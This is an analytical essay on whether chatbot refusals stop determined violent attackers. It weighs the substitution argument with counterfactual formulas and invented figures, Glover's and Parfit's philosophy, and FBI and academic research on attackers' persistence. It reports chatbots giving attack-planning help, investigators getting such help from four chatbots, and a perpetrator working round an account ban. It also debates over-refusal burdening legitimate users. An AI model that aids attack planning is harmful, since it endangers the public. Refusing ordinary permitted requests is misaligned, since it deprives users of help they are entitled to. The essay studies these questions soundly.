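# Do Chatbot Refusals Stop Determined Attackers?

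## Chatbot refusals and the argument that attackers will go elsewhere

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever its user types. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, take questions on nearly any subject. A very small share of their users ask for help hurting someone, and the companies train their chatbots to refuse these requests. A refusal is a reply that withholds some or all of the help the user asked for.

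Someone who plans to attack a school and gets nothing from ChatGPT still has search engines, manuals, forums and other chatbots. If one of those is just as useful, the refusal has changed where the attacker found help without saving anyone. The value of a refusal therefore depends on its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between the harm that follows a refusal and the harm that would have followed an answer.

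### What a chatbot can do with a violent request

A chatbot can answer, answer in part with a warning, refuse flatly, or refuse and point the user towards help. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, includes all four. If the user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules the subject out, the model should answer plainly, and it must not question users about their motives before deciding. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts but leave out detailed instructions, calculations and strategic advice. For example, it should flatly refuse to help with a biological weapon, giving only a one-line apology. If a user asks about methods of suicide, it should decline and give the number of a crisis line. If a user writes only that they want to shoot someone, it should suggest talking to a trusted person or seeking professional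 support, which OpenAI grades as a better response than an apology alone.

In one pair of examples in OpenAI's rules, the model should calculate the volume of a sphere for a user who mentions a bomb but shows no wish to build one, and refuse the same request from a user who says they are building a bomb. OpenAI knows the formula is in any geometry textbook. Its stated reason for refusing is that helping someone who has declared an illicit purpose would amount to endorsing that purpose.

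Partial answers have become more common. Older safety training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on the training of OpenAI's GPT-5, describes a method that judges the reply instead. Training penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can still safely give. The paper reports that GPT-5 did better than an earlier model, o3, on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a technique that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative. So a refusal can now be anything from one line of apology to a page of general information with the dangerous parts left out, and these may well affect a would-be attacker differently.

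Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to decline openly, like a conscientious objector, and not to give a deliberately poor answer while implying that it is the best available. There are good reasons for this rule, but a refused user knows at once to look elsewhere, whereas an attacker who trusted a quietly useless answer might lose days to it.

A chatbot can refuse to give information without discouraging the attack. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as would-be attackers and scored refusal and discouragement separately, and only one of the ten chatbots they tested consistently discouraged users, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

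Unlike refusals, account bans and referrals are decisions about the user. A ban closes the account. In a referral, the company reports the user to the police because it fears violence. A chatbot composes its reply within seconds, mostly from the current conversation, whereas bans and referrals involve monitoring software and human investigators. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, explained in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* that judging a threat means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms and whether they seem able to follow through. A company can take one of these steps without the others. OpenAI banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 but made no referral, and she opened a second account.

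### Why the question became pressing

In 2025 and 2026 police, reporters and lawyers repeatedly found chatbot conversations in attackers' histories. Security Management lists the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, the stabbings at a Finnish school that May and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, adds the New Delhi explosion of November 2025. The shooting at Florida State University happened in April 2025, but the AI Incident Database (2026) dates the first public reports of a link to ChatGPT to a year later, which suggests that any current list is incomplete. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases of AI use in violence and connects them with over 70 deaths, according to the Czech news site Novinky.cz in *S plánováním útoků pomáhala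 AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. The count doesn't show how many of the attackers needed AI. People present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed thirty complaints against OpenAI in a single day, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to the leading AI companies about what they called an "urgent concern", according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They asked for chatbots that withhold information useful for gun violence, and separately for a crisis protocol, human review of high-risk conversations and referral of serious threats.

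The attacks at issue are mainly shootings, stabbings, bombings and vehicle attacks by individuals or small groups. Refusals may matter more for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because few people have the expertise to make them, and someone who is refused help by a capable AI model may not find equally good help elsewhere. Attacking with a knife or a car takes almost no expertise, so the attacker needs less help from a chatbot and a refusal makes less difference.

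### The substitution argument

The case against refusals rests on the idea of a substitute, which is another source or method that a person turns to when the first is closed. According to the substitution argument, refusals prevent no harm because determined attackers get the same help elsewhere. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. The people who would really carry out an attack are determined.
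2. Determined people replace a blocked route with another one.
3. The replacements are as useful as the chatbot's answer would have been.
4. Switching to a replacement costs almost nothing.
5. A refusal has no effect except to withhold information.

Therefore, refusals prevent no harm.

Defenders of the argument that attackers will go elsewhere can make a strong case. Someone who has resolved to kill strangers, and quite possibly to die doing it, has already overcome far larger obstacles than a chatbot's refusal. Such a person usually lacks only a few facts, most of them public. When Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*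 (2026). An attacker refused by one chatbot can easily try others, and some will answer. Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026) reports that US government investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning mass-casualty attacks from four of the most widely used chatbots. Attackers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

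According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI has told a court that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker more than 1,800 times, and that she complained about the newer version and wrote that she would use another AI model. This is a strong illustration of the argument that attackers will go elsewhere, but her stated intention to switch doesn't show whether another model gave her what ChatGPT had refused.

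Proponents of this argument add that refusals harm legitimate users. In *ChatGPT frequent requests refusals*, the blogger de0ch (2024) complains that refusals keep useful computer security knowledge from people who want to understand or defend their systems, while "actual hackers have much better tools" and plenty of open models. If refusals hinder legitimate users without stopping attackers, they do more harm than good.

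AI companies accept this kind of reasoning in some cases. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or reformat most harmful text that a user has supplied. It reasons that the added risk is minimal because the user already has the material, and that many simpler tools could do much of the same work. OpenAI is applying the third and fourth premises here, in a narrow setting where they are very likely true.

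OpenAI's statement about Florida State supports only part of the third premise. It was a reply to an accusation, and in a later motion, described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it did not know the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. OpenAI does not contend in either that refusing would have been pointless. The public availability of each fact also doesn't show that a search engine would have been as useful as the chatbot, since a chatbot selects the facts, fits them to the user's situation and takes follow-up questions. The blogger's point may hold for hackers, who are often skilled and well equipped, but teenagers planning a first and only attack can't be assumed to search as well as professionals do.

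### Which premises can fail alone

The conclusion is that refusals prevent *no* harm. A claim that absolute requires every premise to hold nearly without exception, and for most of the premises, a single exception is enough to disprove it.

Refusals can save lives even if some attackers find help elsewhere. Some people who would have attacked with a chatbot's help may be only half resolved, and give up when it refuses. Others may stay determined but be bad at replacing that help, perhaps because they have fixed on one plan or one source. Still others may find a worse replacement and attack anyway, but kill fewer people or fail, so an attack that follows a refusal doesn't prove that the refusal achieved nothing.

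The argument that attackers will go elsewhere can survive even if switching involves friction, meaning time, effort, skill or risk. If every attacker gets past that friction and finds an equally good source, the same attacks still happen, only later. Friction prevents harm only if it makes some people give up, or if the delay gives a parent or the police time to notice something. Someone defending the argument can therefore concede that switching takes an evening and still keep most of their case.

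According to the substitution argument, refusing has no effect because attackers will get the information elsewhere. The argument fails as stated if a refusal does more than withhold information, but the additional effects could be good or bad. A refusal that directs someone to a crisis line might prevent a death, but refusing might also drive a user from a monitored service to an unmonitored one and remove the last chance of a warning. In that case, refusing could be worse than answering.

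The argument also depends on what "determined" means. A determined attacker is someone who would go on preparing an attack after a given obstacle, so the label means little until the obstacle is specified. The same person may carry on after a refusal but give up after failing to get a gun. The first premise has to be a factual claim about how people who would otherwise have attacked respond to an obstacle the size of a chatbot refusal. Saying that anyone who stops after a refusal was never a real attacker would make the premise true by definition but useless, because it would exclude exactly the people whom refusals stop.

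The argument is strongest when one company considers its own chatbot and assumes that other companies' chatbots won't change. But every company can reason this way, and if they all act on it, every chatbot answers and the third premise becomes true because the companies believed it. Refusals by the whole industry may achieve a lot even if one company's refusal achieves very little, at least where search engines and manuals are poor substitutes. Open-weight models limit what industry-wide refusals could do, since developers cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

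Some reasons for refusing do not depend on whether refusing prevents harm. OpenAI's worry about endorsing a crime would still apply even if every attacker could get help elsewhere. Anthropic holds that causing harm directly is generally worse than facilitating it, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. It says that both may have done wrong, and does not ask whether the burglar could have found another class. A company could accept all five premises and still refuse for such reasons.

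Most thoughtful defenders of this argument would probably accept a weaker conclusion, that refusals prevent too little harm to justify the burden they place on everyone else. A few exceptions would disprove the absolute claim that refusals prevent no harm, but not this weaker one. To refute it, a critic would need some idea of how many attackers give up, how many go elsewhere, and how much less successful those attackers are when they do.

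## What counterfactual impact means and how to calculate it

The counterfactual impact of a refusal is the difference in harm between two versions of events, one in which the chatbot answers a request and one in which it refuses. In both, the same person sends the same request to the same chatbot, with the same plans, skills and access to weapons. A short formula combines the number of refused attackers who give up, the number who go elsewhere and how successful they are there. Only one version of events ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference for a single attacker. Researchers have to estimate it from groups of people, or from similar cases in which an obstacle appeared.

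The comparison holds everything else constant, including every other source of help. The question is therefore narrower than whether chatbots have made attacks more common or whether a company should have released its chatbot.

### Cause, blame and legal liability

A chatbot's answer can contribute to an attack without having any counterfactual impact. Suppose an attacker follows a chatbot's directions to a building but would otherwise have used a map. The directions were part of the attack, but it would have happened the same way without them. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine Mother Jones that a company whose product can encourage people to do harm is participating in that harm and should be liable. Participation in this sense does not depend on whether the attacker had a map.

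Blame depends on what someone knew and intended. A company may deserve little blame for an answer that made an attack possible if the user hid their purpose well, but a good deal for knowingly giving a self-declared killer a fact he already had. Anthropic's rules for Claude list counterfactual impact and responsibility separately, among eight considerations for deciding how much weight to give a possible harm. Another is whether Claude would be the direct cause. Claude's degree of responsibility could depend, for example, on whether a user had deceived it.

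Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which is close to the counterfactual question. They also ask whether the defendant had a duty to the victim and could have foreseen the harm, and American courts may ask whether the defendant's words are protected as free speech. In the suit over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI disputes duty and foreseeability in its motion, and a victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A judge could decide the case on any of these points without considering whether the gunman would have found the same information elsewhere.

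### One reply, one company or every company

The size of the impact also depends on whether the change is to a single reply, one company's policy or every company's policy. If only a single reply changes, the user may still get an answer from the same chatbot seconds later by rewording the request. If one company changes its policy, its chatbot refuses every version of the request that it recognises, and the user has to turn to a competitor or a search engine. If every company changes its policy, competitors' chatbots refuse too, and the user is left with search engines, manuals, forums and open-weight models.

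These can give quite different answers about the same attacker. Suppose he will kill three people if either of two companies' chatbots helps him, and will give up if neither does. At present both would help. If only one company starts refusing, he uses the other's chatbot and three people die, so neither company's refusal saves anyone on its own. If both refuse, three people live. Adding the two separate effects therefore gives zero, although the joint effect is three lives saved.

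The answer also depends on what the other company has already done. If the first company already refuses, a refusal by the second saves all three people.

The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A company controls its own policy, while a legislature or an industry agreement can change every company's. A single reply is seldom the right thing to compare, because a model treats similar messages in much the same way whoever sends them. Anthropic tells Claude that because so many people with different intentions write to it, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

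### Glover's argument and the replies to it

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of problem long before chatbots existed. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who can take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work, but knows that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover found the excuse that someone else would do it anyway alarming because it covers almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since somebody is always willing to do that. He also thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did.

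Glover first separated the claim that an act makes *little* difference from the claim that it makes *none*. The first often rests on an illusion of scale. A donation that saves one person from famine does a great deal of good, even though the famine continues. In other cases each act really does have a tiny effect. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still lose their lunch, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and he called this the principle of divisibility.

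The principle fits some effects of refusals, such as delay. If ten companies each add a little to the time an attacker needs, each can claim a share of whatever the total delay achieves. The principle doesn't fit the two chatbots, where the attacker either gets help or doesn't. Glover compared cases with a sharp threshold like this to an election, in which a vote has no effect on the outcome unless it changes who wins.

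Glover rejected the familiar reply "what if everyone did that?" for acts that make no difference at all. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the question must include every relevant fact about the situation. The scientist must therefore ask what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally good replacement was waiting*, and again nothing would change. Other philosophers had proposed leaving out some facts about what other people do. Glover objected that this can lead to disaster, as when a country disarms because it would be good if all countries did, and its armed neighbours destroy it.

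Glover had more hope for the side effects of refusing. A scientist who declines a job in weapons research is free to do something useful, and his refusal may lower the field's standing among his colleagues. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each seller frightens others into selling. Glover called these spirals. AI companies could enter one if each firm that relaxed its rules gave the next a reason to follow. A market leader's decision would matter more than a minor firm's, much as Glover thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have an enormous influence that most people's could not.

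The scientist might also take the job and secretly work as slowly as he can. Glover doubted this was wise, because someone who lies constantly in one part of life may find it hard to keep the habit out of the rest. A chatbot that gave attackers deliberately poor answers would be doing something similar, and Anthropic's rules forbid this.

Glover accepted the "no difference" argument as an excuse when the side effects are too weak. He would not appeal to what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, named after the Russian writer's statement that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover thought this principle put too much value on keeping one's own hands clean when other people suffer for it. He also thought that people who accept the "no difference" argument should sometimes keep quiet about it, and he admitted to hiding this conclusion at the end of his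 paper.

Bernard Williams had defended something close to the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his best-known example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious the visitor should accept. He thought that people who treat their own moral revulsion as just another unpleasant sensation lose their integrity. Glover answered that people can examine such a feeling, decide it was exaggerated and keep their integrity. OpenAI's worry about endorsing a crime looks closer to Williams's view than to Glover's.

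Fairness is another possible objection. Glover argued that it is unfair to stop helping push a stalled car, because the others must push harder, but not unfair to stay home on election day, because that adds no work for other voters. The teaching notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) point out that someone who cares about fairness may think shirking is wrong even if it burdens no one. An AI company that answers everything probably does burden others, since it can take customers from companies that refuse.

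*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the reply most relevant to the two chatbots. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit argued that each still acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm. On this view, both companies do wrong by answering, even though the counterfactual impact of either refusal alone is zero. But this argument applies only to a group of companies that could together have prevented the deaths. If the attacker would have got equally good help from an open-weight model, the two companies could not have prevented any deaths even by both refusing.

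### The formula

Glover's scientist knows that an equally good replacement is waiting. A chatbot company doesn't, so it has to work with shares and chances. Take a group of people who are seriously considering an attack and ask a chatbot for help. For each person,

Harm if answered = qA × hA

Harm if refused = s × qS × hS + (1 − s) × q0 × h0

Here s is the share of refused people who find a substitute, q is the chance that a person attacks, and h is the average number of deaths if they do. The subscript A marks people the chatbot answered, S those who found a substitute after a refusal, and 0 those left without help.

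This example applies the formula to 1,000 serious askers, using invented values. If the chatbot answers, 2% of the askers attack and kill three people each on average, so there are 20 attacks and 60 deaths. If it refuses, 90% find a substitute. Of these 900, 1.8% attack and kill an average of 2.8 people each, which gives about 16 attacks and 45 deaths. Of the 100 who find no substitute, 1% attack and kill two people each, which adds one attack and two deaths. The total is about 47 deaths, so the refusals prevent about 13.

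Refusals prevent three attacks in this invented world, but an observer would probably conclude that they are useless. About 17 attacks still happen, and in all but one of them the attacker was refused and then found help elsewhere. The three prevented attacks leave no records to study.

If both groups were equally dangerous to begin with, most of the lives saved, eight or nine, came from the 900 people who found a substitute but got somewhat worse help. Only four came from stopping the 100 who found no substitute. In reality, the people who keep looking are likely to be more determined, which would make the 100 less dangerous from the start and reduce their share of the lives saved further.

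If the substitute encourages violence, or if nobody monitors it and a warning sign goes unnoticed, qS might rise from 1.8% to 2.4%. With everything else unchanged, the refusals would then lead to about 62 deaths, two more than if the chatbot had answered. The break-even point is a qS of just over 2.3%, so in this example the whole benefit of refusing disappears if the substitute makes people only slightly more likely to attack than the chatbot would.

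| Invented case, per 1,000 serious askers | Deaths if answered | Deaths if refused | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% find a somewhat worse substitute | 60 | 47.4 | 12.6 |
| Everyone finds that same substitute | 60 | 50.4 | 9.6 |
| 90% find a substitute as good as the chatbot | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Everyone finds a substitute as good as the chatbot | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% find a substitute that raises the chance of attack to 2.4% | 60 | 62.5 | −2.5 |

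Subtracting the second line of the formula from the first shows what it takes for refusals to have exactly no effect:

Harm prevented = s × (qA × hA − qS × hS) + (1 − s) × (qA × hA − q0 × h0)

Counterfactual impact can be zero in three ways. Everyone might find a substitute that leads to as many expected deaths as the chatbot's answer would have. Help might make no difference, so that people are just as dangerous without the chatbot or any substitute. Or the lives saved by refusing some users might equal the lives lost by refusing others, as they do at the break-even point.

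The substitution argument relies on the first way. Under its second premise, s is 100%, and under its third and fourth, the substitute is as dangerous as the chatbot. The fifth rules out any change in q from the refusal itself, such as when a crisis line talks someone out of attacking. Delay counts only if it lowers q, because the formula has no separate term for it.

The weaker conclusion, that refusals prevent too little harm to justify their downsides, requires the result to be small but not necessarily zero. If 99% of the askers find a perfect substitute, refusals prevent 0.4 deaths out of 60.

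### Everyone else who sends the same message

The formula covers only people who might attack, and a chatbot can rarely tell who they are. If one sender in 1,000 is serious, then under the first set of invented values a company would have to refuse about 79,000 people to prevent one death. Whether that is worth it depends on what the other senders wanted and how much they lose by being refused.

Legitimate users can look elsewhere too. If finding another source takes almost no effort, as the substitution argument assumes, a refusal does a curious student almost no harm. Critics of refusals can't easily claim both that attackers can replace the answer effortlessly and that everyone else suffers badly without it. Their best response is that an attacker has a stronger motive to keep looking than a student does, which is probably true for many requests.

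Anthropic asks Claude to weigh these groups by imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. In Anthropic's example, the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. Most senders would be curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so an answer would give the few with bad intentions little extra help. Claude should therefore probably explain what to avoid. The severity of the possible harm can reverse the decision. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, and should carry out other tasks even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small.

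The free availability of information is a reason to provide it, but not a decisive one. In the same document where Anthropic tells Claude to consider counterfactual impact, it says Claude should be more hesitant if a user asks instead for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, "even if the user could get this information elsewhere". Anthropic again applies the Solzhenitsyn principle here, reasoning that helping without hesitation would not fit Claude's character.

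The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a presumption of good intent. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list, although a thief could send the same question. OpenAI accepts this because withholding all knowledge that could conceivably be misused would be impractical. It treats later abuse as the user's misconduct, for which it may act against the account. The Model Spec's ban on detailed instructions for causing harm has no exception for instructions that are already public. Its rule on private information about people explicitly requires the model to refuse even if the information is somewhere online.

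### The "already public" defence

OpenAI has relied more heavily on the argument that information was already public when defending answers its chatbot gave to attackers. Mother Jones reports that after the Las Vegas explosion, a spokesperson said ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. The company gave a similar response over Florida State, saying the information was available across public sources.

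Such a statement may well be accurate, but it shows only that a substitute existed. In the formula, s is the share of people who would have found one in time to use it. The Florida State gunman sent his last question minutes before he began shooting. A search engine might have served him just as well at that point, but the existence of a web page with the answer doesn't prove that he would have found it in time.

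The defence also does little to establish how useful the substitute would have been. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots let vulnerable people produce, in minutes, plans they could not have put together themselves. If she is right, hS can be lower than hA even when every fact in the chatbot's answer is public. The defence is more plausible for people with relevant training, which the Las Vegas attacker may have had as a military veteran.

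The chance of attacking can differ as well. A threat assessor with psychiatric expertise, who had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, told the magazine that getting technical information from one gives insecure people a feeling of power. That would raise qA, though a successful web search might give some of them the same feeling. The warnings OpenAI mentions could lower qA by putting some users off. An answer from ChatGPT could then be safer than a web page with the same facts and no warning, but that would be a separate defence from the one about public information.

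Even if OpenAI is right about both men, its policy applies to everyone who sends similar questions, including people who would not have known where else to look.

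## How determined people who plan attacks are

The substitution argument starts from the premise that people who would really carry out an attack are determined enough to keep preparing after a chatbot refuses to help. Getting past a refusal may take no more than a few minutes and another search. The premise therefore requires only that nearly all of these attackers would get past an obstacle this small, even if larger ones would stop them.

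Whether an obstacle stops someone depends on its kind as well as its size. Someone who would drive for hours to buy a gun might drop the plan because a friend asked what was wrong. Persistence also changes over time, so a person who would have given up at one point may keep going two months later.

Anger, fantasy, long planning and competence can all look like determination. Most angry people never take a step towards hurting anyone, and people can fantasise about an attack for years without preparing one. Long planning is better evidence because it takes effort, but a plan can also last for months because the planner keeps putting it off. Competence is the ability to find another way when one is blocked. A fully determined person can still be bad at this, in which case the argument's second or third premise fails.

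### Three people who send the same message

Imagine that three people ask a chatbot for help attacking a building. Tom has just lost his job and is venting, and he will forget the message by dinner. Leo is 17 and has spent months writing about attacking his school, but he has no weapon and his feelings about the idea change from day to day. Marcus owns a gun and has chosen a date next week.

If the chatbot refuses, Tom drops the matter and Marcus probably looks elsewhere. Leo might do either. Tom was never going to attack anyone, so a company would be wrong to count his refusal as a success. The substitution argument describes Marcus well, but it also depends on Leo either behaving like Marcus or never having been dangerous.

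Even Marcus's determination is uncertain, because his date and weapon show how far he has prepared but not what would make him stop. The first premise therefore depends on how many eventual attackers are still like Leo when they ask for help.

### How long attackers plan

The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who carried out shootings in American public places between 2000 and 2013. The data came almost entirely from police investigative files. Two researchers coded each case independently, and a third then reviewed it.

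The researchers could determine how long planning lasted for 34 attackers, of whom 26 (77%) planned for a week or longer. They counted preparation, the time spent obtaining weapons and equipment, separately. Of the attackers whose preparation time they could determine, 46% spent a week or longer preparing. Four attackers took less than 24 hours to plan and prepare.

The sample leaned towards planners because the researchers left out attacks that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. They also included only cases with detailed files. The 63 shootings they studied killed more people on average than the other 97 on the FBI's list, and more often ended in the attacker's suicide.

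These attackers were clearly not all acting on impulse, but the length of their planning is weak evidence of how they would have responded to obstacles, because many of them had fairly easy access to a weapon and a target. Of the 63, 25 bought a gun legally for the attack, another 22 already had one, and seven borrowed or took one from someone they knew. Only five stole a gun or bought one illegally. Most also attacked a place they already had a connection with, often a school or workplace.

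### Suicidal attackers

Many attackers had been suicidal, which could make them either harder or easier to stop. Silver and colleagues found evidence of suicidal thoughts or attempts before the attack in 30 of their 63 cases. They found five attackers with no such history and could not tell for the other 28, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 92%. For 21 of the 30, the thoughts or attempts came within a year of the shooting.

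The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley built a larger database of American attackers who killed at least four people in public. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) used it to study 170 attackers from 1966 to 2019. The researchers classed 53 as suicidal beforehand, 68 as intending to die in the attack, and 47 as neither. The first two groups make up about 70% of the sample. The researchers worked from public records and treated missing information as a "no", so they may have missed some suicidal attackers.

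In an interview carried by Utah Public Radio (2022), Densley said that mass shooters reach a crisis in which they no longer care whether they live or die, and that they intend the shooting as a final act. Such a person has little reason to fear arrest or punishment and may find a chatbot's refusal trivial. But suicidal crises often pass, which is one reason removing a method of suicide can save lives.

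Mass shooters may not respond to obstacles as other suicidal people do. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* discusses a theory that people who blame themselves for their troubles are more likely to turn to suicide. Most of the attackers the FBI studied blamed somebody else. Silver and colleagues identified a grievance in 50 of the 63 cases, usually over something another person or an employer had done.

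One comparison suggests that suicidal plotters are, if anything, more likely than others to carry out their attacks. In *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings*, Winch, Alexander and colleagues (2024) compared 80 school shootings in which at least one person was injured with 149 plots that ended before anyone was hurt. Among the cases whose motive they could classify and analyse, 39 of 71 completed attacks had a suicidal motive, compared with 26 of 115 averted ones. After they adjusted for age, accomplices and whether plotters had revealed their intentions beforehand, the odds of completion were more than four times as high for suicidal plotters as for those with a grievance.

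Part of that gap may come from how the researchers assigned motives. They counted a case as suicidal if the attacker died by suicide or provoked the police into killing them, and this category took priority over every other motive. A suicidal motive is obvious when the attacker dies, but a teenager arrested at home may never mention one. The result still makes it hard to treat suicidality as a sign of wavering.

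### Telling someone beforehand

Leakage, when a would-be attacker tells someone else about their violent intent, might seem better evidence of doubt, since someone with no doubts has good reason to keep quiet. Silver and colleagues found leakage in 35 of their 63 cases, including seven of the eight attackers under 18. Peterson and colleagues found it in 79 of their 170, and they cite a US Secret Service review of 37 school shootings in which at least one other person knew in advance in 81% of them.

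Peterson and colleagues tested whether leakage looked more like a cry for help or a bid for fame. About two-thirds of the attackers who had been suicidal beforehand leaked, compared with a third of those who had not. Attackers who had previously been in counselling had seven times the odds of leaking. The researchers report no link between leakage and fame-seeking. Their results table shows a strong link, but this looks like a copying error because the figures are identical to those for age. They concluded that leakage is best understood as a cry for help.

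Someone who cries for help may still not be ready to stop, however. More than half of the leaks were general talk of violence rather than a specific plan for a shooting. The attackers who leaked also killed more people on average, 8.5 compared with 6.1 for those who didn't. If they had doubts, they did not act on them. The finding fits people like Leo, but it also fits desperate people who have already made up their minds.

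### What threat assessors see

The most direct testimony about ambivalence comes from threat assessors, specialists who judge whether a person is moving towards violence and how to intervene. One with decades of casework told Mother Jones in 2026 that mass shooters, especially young ones, are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves. He drew on confidential investigations, and the magazine did not name him. For its wider reporting on chatbots and violence, the magazine interviewed five threat assessment leaders, most of whom also asked for anonymity. Outsiders cannot check how many of their cases involved ambivalence or how they recognised it.

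Even so, the view deserves some weight, because threat assessors meet people while they are planning, when they can still change their minds. But the assessors' experience is also biased, because they meet people whom somebody has reported. Some of these people would never have attacked anyway, but when they accept help and don't attack, they can look like would-be attackers who changed their minds.

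The claim is also mainly about young attackers, and most mass shooters are not especially young. The average age in the FBI's sample was nearly 38, and only 21 of Peterson and colleagues' 170 attackers were 20 or younger. If ambivalence is mostly limited to teenagers, refusals may do more to prevent school attacks than workplace ones.

A threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often work around an account ban "and keep going". In a recent case, he said, a perpetrator got round a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts. A ban is probably a bigger obstacle than a single refusal, so this is evidence for the first premise. But the perpetrator was making threats, and people may be more willing to persist with threats than with killing.

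Organised terrorists are likely to be more persistent still. If one member has doubts, the others can keep them committed or give the task to someone else, so one person's doubts are much less likely to prevent the attack. Lone-actor terrorists, who attack for a cause without a group directing them, share the ideology but lack this support. Studies of mass shooters can't establish how persistent that combination makes them, because few of the shooters studied had political motives. In the FBI's sample of 63, two acted mainly from ideology and two more committed hate crimes.

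### Why studies of attackers overstate determination

A study of completed attacks contains only people whom nothing stopped. Silver and colleagues found that in 52 of their 63 cases, somebody who had noticed worrying behaviour spoke to the future attacker about it. In 26 cases somebody reported the person to the police. All of them attacked anyway, which sounds like remarkable persistence. But if a worried conversation had led another man to abandon his plan, there would have been no shooting and he would not have been in the study. (Much of the worrying behaviour was also not about violence. It included signs of poor mental health and conflicts with other people.)

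A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 100 people would carry out an attack if nothing got in their way. If they met an obstacle the size of a refusal, 60 would get past it and 40 would give up. Half of each group happens to meet such an obstacle, so 20 people give up and 80 attack. A researcher who studies the 80 attackers finds 30 who met the obstacle, all of whom got past it, so the rate of persistence appears to be 100% when it is really 60%.

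The same 80 attackers also include 20 who never met the obstacle but would have given up if they had. These 20 matter most for judging the value of refusals, but nothing in their files would distinguish them from the rest. A completed attack therefore shows that the attacker got past the obstacles he met, but not that he would have got past a refusal if his chatbot had given him one.

Interviews can help a little, because a surviving attacker can describe his doubts. Peterson and Densley also carried out about 50 interviews with perpetrators and people who knew them, according to PBS's *What research says about identifying people who might commit mass shootings*. But the perpetrators still went ahead, and they may misremember what would have stopped them or not be honest about it.

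Recent work has better records but still covers only attacks that happened. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale, 2026) describes a database of 175 American mass shooters from 1999 to 2024, built from more than 154,000 pages of mostly official documents. So far it includes only attackers with documented leakage or other warning signs, and its creators caution against using it to estimate how common any behaviour is among mass shooters generally. Another 2026 study, *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators*, also covers 175 shooters, with the same restriction. Schildkraut and colleagues plan to add more attacks in 2027, which should make such estimates possible but won't add anyone who planned an attack and never carried it out.

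### What averted plots can add

*What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings* (Silva and Greene-Colozzi, 2022) covers 176 American plots and attacks from 2000 to 2019 in which the perpetrator killed, or meant to kill, at least four people at a school. Four or more people died in 14 of them. In another 52, the attacker shot at least one victim but killed fewer than four. In the other 110, no victim was shot.

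| What ended the plot or attack | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plotter's own leakage | 72 |
| Someone discovered the plan | 19 |
| The attacker died by suicide first | 6 |
| The attacker backed out after starting | 4 |
| Someone talked the attacker out of it | 3 |
| Someone physically stopped the attacker | 3 |
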